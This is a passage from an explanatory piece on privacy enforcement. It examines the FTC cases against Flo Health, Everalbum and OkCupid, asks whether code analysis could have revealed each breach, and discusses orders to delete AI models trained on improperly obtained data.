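Flo's users record their periods, symptoms and pregnancies. The FTC's complaint *In the Matter of Flo Health, Inc*, announced in January 2021, quotes privacy policies in force from August 2017 to February 2019. In them, Flo said it might share some personal data with other companies, but not "information regarding your marked cycles, pregnancy, symptoms, notes". From May 2018, it also promised never to give health data to two companies, AppsFlyer and Flurry.

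Flo's app contained software development kits (SDKs), which are ready-made code from other companies. Flo used them to log events, such as a user opening a screen, and gave many events descriptive names. When a user entered the week of her pregnancy, the app logged `R_PREGNANCY_WEEK_CHOSEN`. The FTC alleged that Facebook and Flurry had received such events, along with identifiers for the user's phone, since June 2016, and that three other services received them later. Flo allegedly began sending them to AppsFlyer in May 2018, the same month it promised not to.

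In February 2019, the Wall Street Journal reported that it had intercepted the Flo app's traffic to Facebook. The traffic showed when a user was having her period and whether she intended to get pregnant. According to the FTC, Flo stopped sending health information to Facebook the day after the report.

The final settlement, in June 2021, required Flo to get users' consent before sharing health information, notify those affected, obtain an independent privacy review and tell the recipients to destroy the data. The FTC's summary of these terms did not mention any models that the recipients might have trained on the data. Flo Health disputed the FTC's account in *Flo's Response to the FTC Settlement (updated)* (2024). It denied sharing health information with advertising companies without permission and said it had shared limited data to measure the app's performance.

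Users also sued Flo, Meta (Facebook's owner), Google and Flurry. Their expert witness, the computer scientist Serge Egelman, tested old versions of the app, decompiled them, read source code that Flo had handed over and recorded the app's traffic. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Amended Order re Post-Trial Motions* (2025) describes what he found when a new user answered a question and tapped "Next":

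1. A callback that was waiting for the tap set off a Flo function called `LOG_SINGLE_EVENT`, which took a name for the question and a value for the answer.
2. That function called several others, ending with `LOG_EVENT_FACEBOOK`.
3. This started Facebook's SDK, which added the phone's identifiers and sent everything to Meta.

FlowDroid is designed to find routes like this, which start at a callback and reach the network through a series of calls. But its taint rules might not have followed all of the data. The table gives examples from the trial. Its last column is inferred from the values Meta received.

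| What the user entered | What Facebook's SDK received | Would FlowDroid's default rules follow it? |
|---|---|---|
| "I want to get pregnant" | `GOAL:GET_PREGNANT` | Perhaps not, if the app chose a fixed phrase for each button |
| The date of her last period | "known" | Probably not, because the date only determined which word the app sent |
| Her year of birth | Her age | Yes, if the analyst listed the birth-year field as a source |
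| Her answers about her cycle | The day of her cycle, such as 16 | Yes, if the analyst listed those fields as sources |

The event names pose the same problem. Sending `R_PREGNANCY_WEEK_CHOSEN` is an implicit flow, because it reveals that the user is pregnant but contains nothing she typed. A person could still have found this flow by searching the decompiled app for calls to Facebook's SDK and reading the event names. The code was in the app when Flo's promise took effect, about 18 months before the newspaper's report.

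On August 1, 2025, the jury found that Meta had violated a California law against recording confidential communications without consent. The jury did not decide whether Flo had deceived anyone. Google and Flurry had settled before the trial and Flo settled during it, according to *Frasco v. Flo Health Inc*, a page by Labaton Keller Sucharow, one of the plaintiffs' law firms. Shortly before Flo settled, the judge told the plaintiffs that one of their claims against the company, under a medical confidentiality law, seemed to have "an insurmountable problem".

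The lawsuit also produced evidence about what happened after the data left the phone. The FTC had written in 2021 that Facebook didn't know the events included health data. In 2025, the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the plaintiffs had evidence that could show Meta intended to record users' communications, including evidence of attempts to keep collecting the information after Flo tried to remove the SDK. The plaintiffs also had evidence of how Meta used the data for advertising and machine learning, which nobody could have learned from the app.

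The settlements with Flo, Google and Flurry total $59.5 million. Law360's *Judge 'Put Off' By Atty Fee Bid In $59.5M Menstrual App Deal* reported in October 2026 that the judge said he would approve them. Meta could owe far more, as Bloomberg Law's *Meta Wants to Dodge Billions in Damages in Flo App Privacy Case* (2025) reported that the users' lawyers wanted $5,000 per class member.

### Everalbum: photos kept and used on the server

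Everalbum's app Ever, which about 12 million people installed, stored users' photos on the company's servers. Everalbum told people who asked about deleting their accounts that deactivation would "permanently delete all photos and videos". The FTC alleged in *In the Matter of Everalbum, Inc* that, until at least October 2019, the company deleted none of the photos of users who had deactivated their accounts. About 36,000 people had done so since January 2017.

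The second alleged falsehood concerned face recognition, which Ever used to group photos by the people in them. From July 2018, a help page implied that this feature ran only if the user turned it on. But until April 2019 it was on by default for everyone outside the European Union and three US states, and they had no way to turn it off.

Everalbum also used the photos to develop its own face recognition technology. The FTC alleged that the company extracted millions of faces from users' photos and combined them with public datasets to make four new datasets between September 2017 and August 2019. It discarded the technology it built with the first two datasets. It used the technology it built with the fourth in Ever and in products it sold to other businesses under the name Paravision.

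For the fourth dataset, Everalbum took faces only from the photos of users who had agreed to face recognition. But the pop-up asking for their agreement described a feature that would "automatically create albums of you and your friends", and did not mention training. The FTC's complaint described the training in detail, but its two counts covered only the statements about deletion and about control over face recognition. The case therefore doesn't establish that training on the photos was itself deceptive.

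Analyzing the app could have revealed little of this, because Everalbum kept and used the photos on its servers. An analyst could have noticed that the app had no way to turn off face recognition, but so could an attentive user.

Tests of the finished models would not have exposed the false promise about deletion either, because the scripts that compiled Everalbum's training datasets left out faces from accounts that users had already deactivated. The company could therefore identify those users' photos, but it still kept them.

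The FTC did not say in its complaint how it discovered the problem. Some of its evidence, such as the rules in the scripts and the models that Everalbum discarded, probably came from the company's records or staff.

### OkCupid: a transfer between acquaintances

In 2014, OkCupid's privacy policy allowed the company to share users' personal information with service providers, business partners, companies in the same corporate family and authorities with a legal demand. OkCupid promised to let users opt out before it shared their information with anyone else.

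That September, Matthew Zeiler, the founder of the AI company Clarifai, emailed one of OkCupid's founders. Zeiler wrote that Clarifai was collecting data and that OkCupid "must have a HUGE amount of awesome data for this", as quoted in Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* alleged that OkCupid then gave Clarifai access to nearly three million user photos and to demographic and location data. Clarifai did not pay for the data or provide any service in return, and the companies signed no agreement restricting its use. OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai.

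The New York Times reported on Clarifai's use of OkCupid users' photos in 2019, and the FTC then began investigating. According to the FTC, OkCupid and its owner, Match, told the newspaper in a statement that they had not helped Clarifai. OkCupid also told users that any suggestion that it had released their information to Clarifai was false. The FTC brought its case only after winning an enforcement action in federal court.

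PPC Land's *OkCupid gave nearly 3 million user photos to a facial recognition startup* reports that OkCupid and a Match company settled with the FTC on March 30, 2026, without admitting or denying the allegations. The settlement bars them from misrepresenting their privacy practices. It carried no fine because, according to Reuters, the FTC has no authority to impose penalties for the violations it alleged. State courts can be much harsher. In October 2026, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion over false statements about privacy, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*. That case did not concern AI training.

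Static analysis of the OkCupid app could not have found the transfer to Clarifai, because the data did not go through users' phones. Even a data lineage system inside the company might have missed it if someone had copied the files by hand. A review of OkCupid's contracts would also have missed the transfer, because OkCupid had no contract with Clarifai.

### Deleting the models

The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* required Everalbum to delete models as well as photos. The company had 30 days to delete the photos and videos of people who had deactivated their accounts, and 90 days to delete any "face embeddings" (numerical descriptions of faces) made without the user's consent. Within the same 90 days, it had to delete every model or algorithm developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information, including face images, from users of its Ever app.

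This last requirement works like the merge rule in taint analysis, because one user's photo is enough to require deleting a model trained on millions. It was also broader than the rule for face embeddings, since it made no exception for users who had consented. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, called the remedy a "course correction", according to the legal publisher JD Supra. Earlier settlements, including one with Google and YouTube, had let companies keep technology they developed from data they were accused of misusing.

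A company can comply fully with such an order only if it has reliable records of which models used the data. The order also doesn't clearly cover a new model trained only on the outputs of a forbidden one. Everalbum could have argued that it developed such a model without using anyone's biometric information.

The FTC relied mainly on Everalbum's word that it had deleted the models, and the order did not require an independent technical check. The company had to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury and file a compliance report a year later. The FTC could also demand records and interview staff who agreed to talk. MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms* reports that the FTC promised to publish the compliance report with any trade secrets removed.

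Clarifai, which the FTC did not accuse of wrongdoing, certified to the agency in April 2026 that it had deleted the OkCupid data. It then told the office of Representative Lori Trahan that it had also deleted any models trained on the data. Reuters asked how many models there were and how long Clarifai had used them, but received no reply. Deleting a model can't undo the benefit a company has already gained from it, and Clarifai had received the photos more than eleven years earlier.

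### How long each case took

| | Flo | Everalbum | OkCupid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged breach began | August 2017, when the promise took effect | By 2017 | September 2014 |
| Newspaper report that exposed it | February 2019 | None cited by the FTC | 2019 |
| FTC settlement | June 2021 | May 2021 | March 2026 |
| Time from breach to settlement | Nearly 4 years | About 4 years | 11½ years |
| Main evidence | Traffic, later supported by code and testimony | Probably company records or staff | Emails and other documents |
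| Could the app's code have revealed it? | Yes | Only the missing off switch | No |

Three cases are too few to show that server-side breaches take longer to resolve. The alleged concealment and the court fight may explain much of the delay in OkCupid's case.

Documents can show why companies shared data, which code usually can't. Zeiler's email showed why Clarifai wanted the photos, and the founders' investments suggested why OkCupid agreed. But outsiders usually need legal powers to obtain such evidence, and people may not tell the truth when questioned. If the FTC's account is correct, an auditor who had asked OkCupid about Clarifai in 2019 would have received a false denial. An auditor could reduce this risk by requiring sworn answers, questioning engineers and executives separately, and checking whether executives have invested in companies that might want the data.

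### Breaches that never become cases

The FTC can bring a case only over a breach that someone has discovered, so its cases are a poor guide to how often companies break their promises. Suppose 100 companies break a promise in their apps' code and another 100 do so on their servers. If investigators discovered 20 of the app breaches and two of the server breaches, and the FTC brought a case over each, server breaches would seem ten times rarer even though the two kinds were equally common.

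These cases also cannot provide a real figure to replace the 20% rate of false denials assumed in earlier examples. Finding one would require checking a random sample of companies, including those that nobody suspects.

The delays also matter for AI developers, because chatbots have been in wide use for only a few years. If a developer broke a promise about training in January 2023 and the case moved at the same pace as OkCupid's, the settlement would come in mid-2034.
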